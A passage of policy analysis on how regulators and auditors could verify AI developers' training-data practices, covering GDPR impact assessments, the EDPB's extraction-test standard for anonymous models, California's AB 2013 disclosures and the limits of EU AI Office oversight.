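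Those results would fit better in a data protection impact assessment, an internal document that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. Article 35 already requires it to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The law doesn't require a developer to train comparison models for this, but a regulator could reject an assessment that contains no evidence. Extraction tests are already relevant because the EDPB, in Opinion 28/2024, accepts a claim that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

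California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to disclose the sources and owners of their datasets and the number and types of data points, as Johnston explains in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were similarly general, with broad descriptions and no details of specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

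### Who could verify the results

The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template correctly, demand changes, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it does not check whether a provider trained on particular works. Data protection authorities are better placed to judge necessity, because they enforce the GDPR and can demand internal evidence. Few are likely to have the staff and computers to repeat a large ablation, so most would have to commission an outside laboratory or inspect the developer's code, logs and trained models.

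Auditors could check identifier rates and excluded sources if they could search the corpus. The Canadian investigation suggests such searches are technically possible. When OpenAI can't confirm that information in its training data belongs to the person asking for it, it tells them only whether their name appears there. A company that can search its training data for a name should also be able to check it against a list of people-search sites.

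Outside researchers can run some extraction tests without the developer's help, especially on models with public weights. For closed models, they depend on the developer's interface, which may block or limit repeated queries. They also can't tell whether a correct answer came from the training data or from a guess unless they know what was in the corpus. An auditor with confidential access to the corpus could check a sample of answers against it and publish only the totals.
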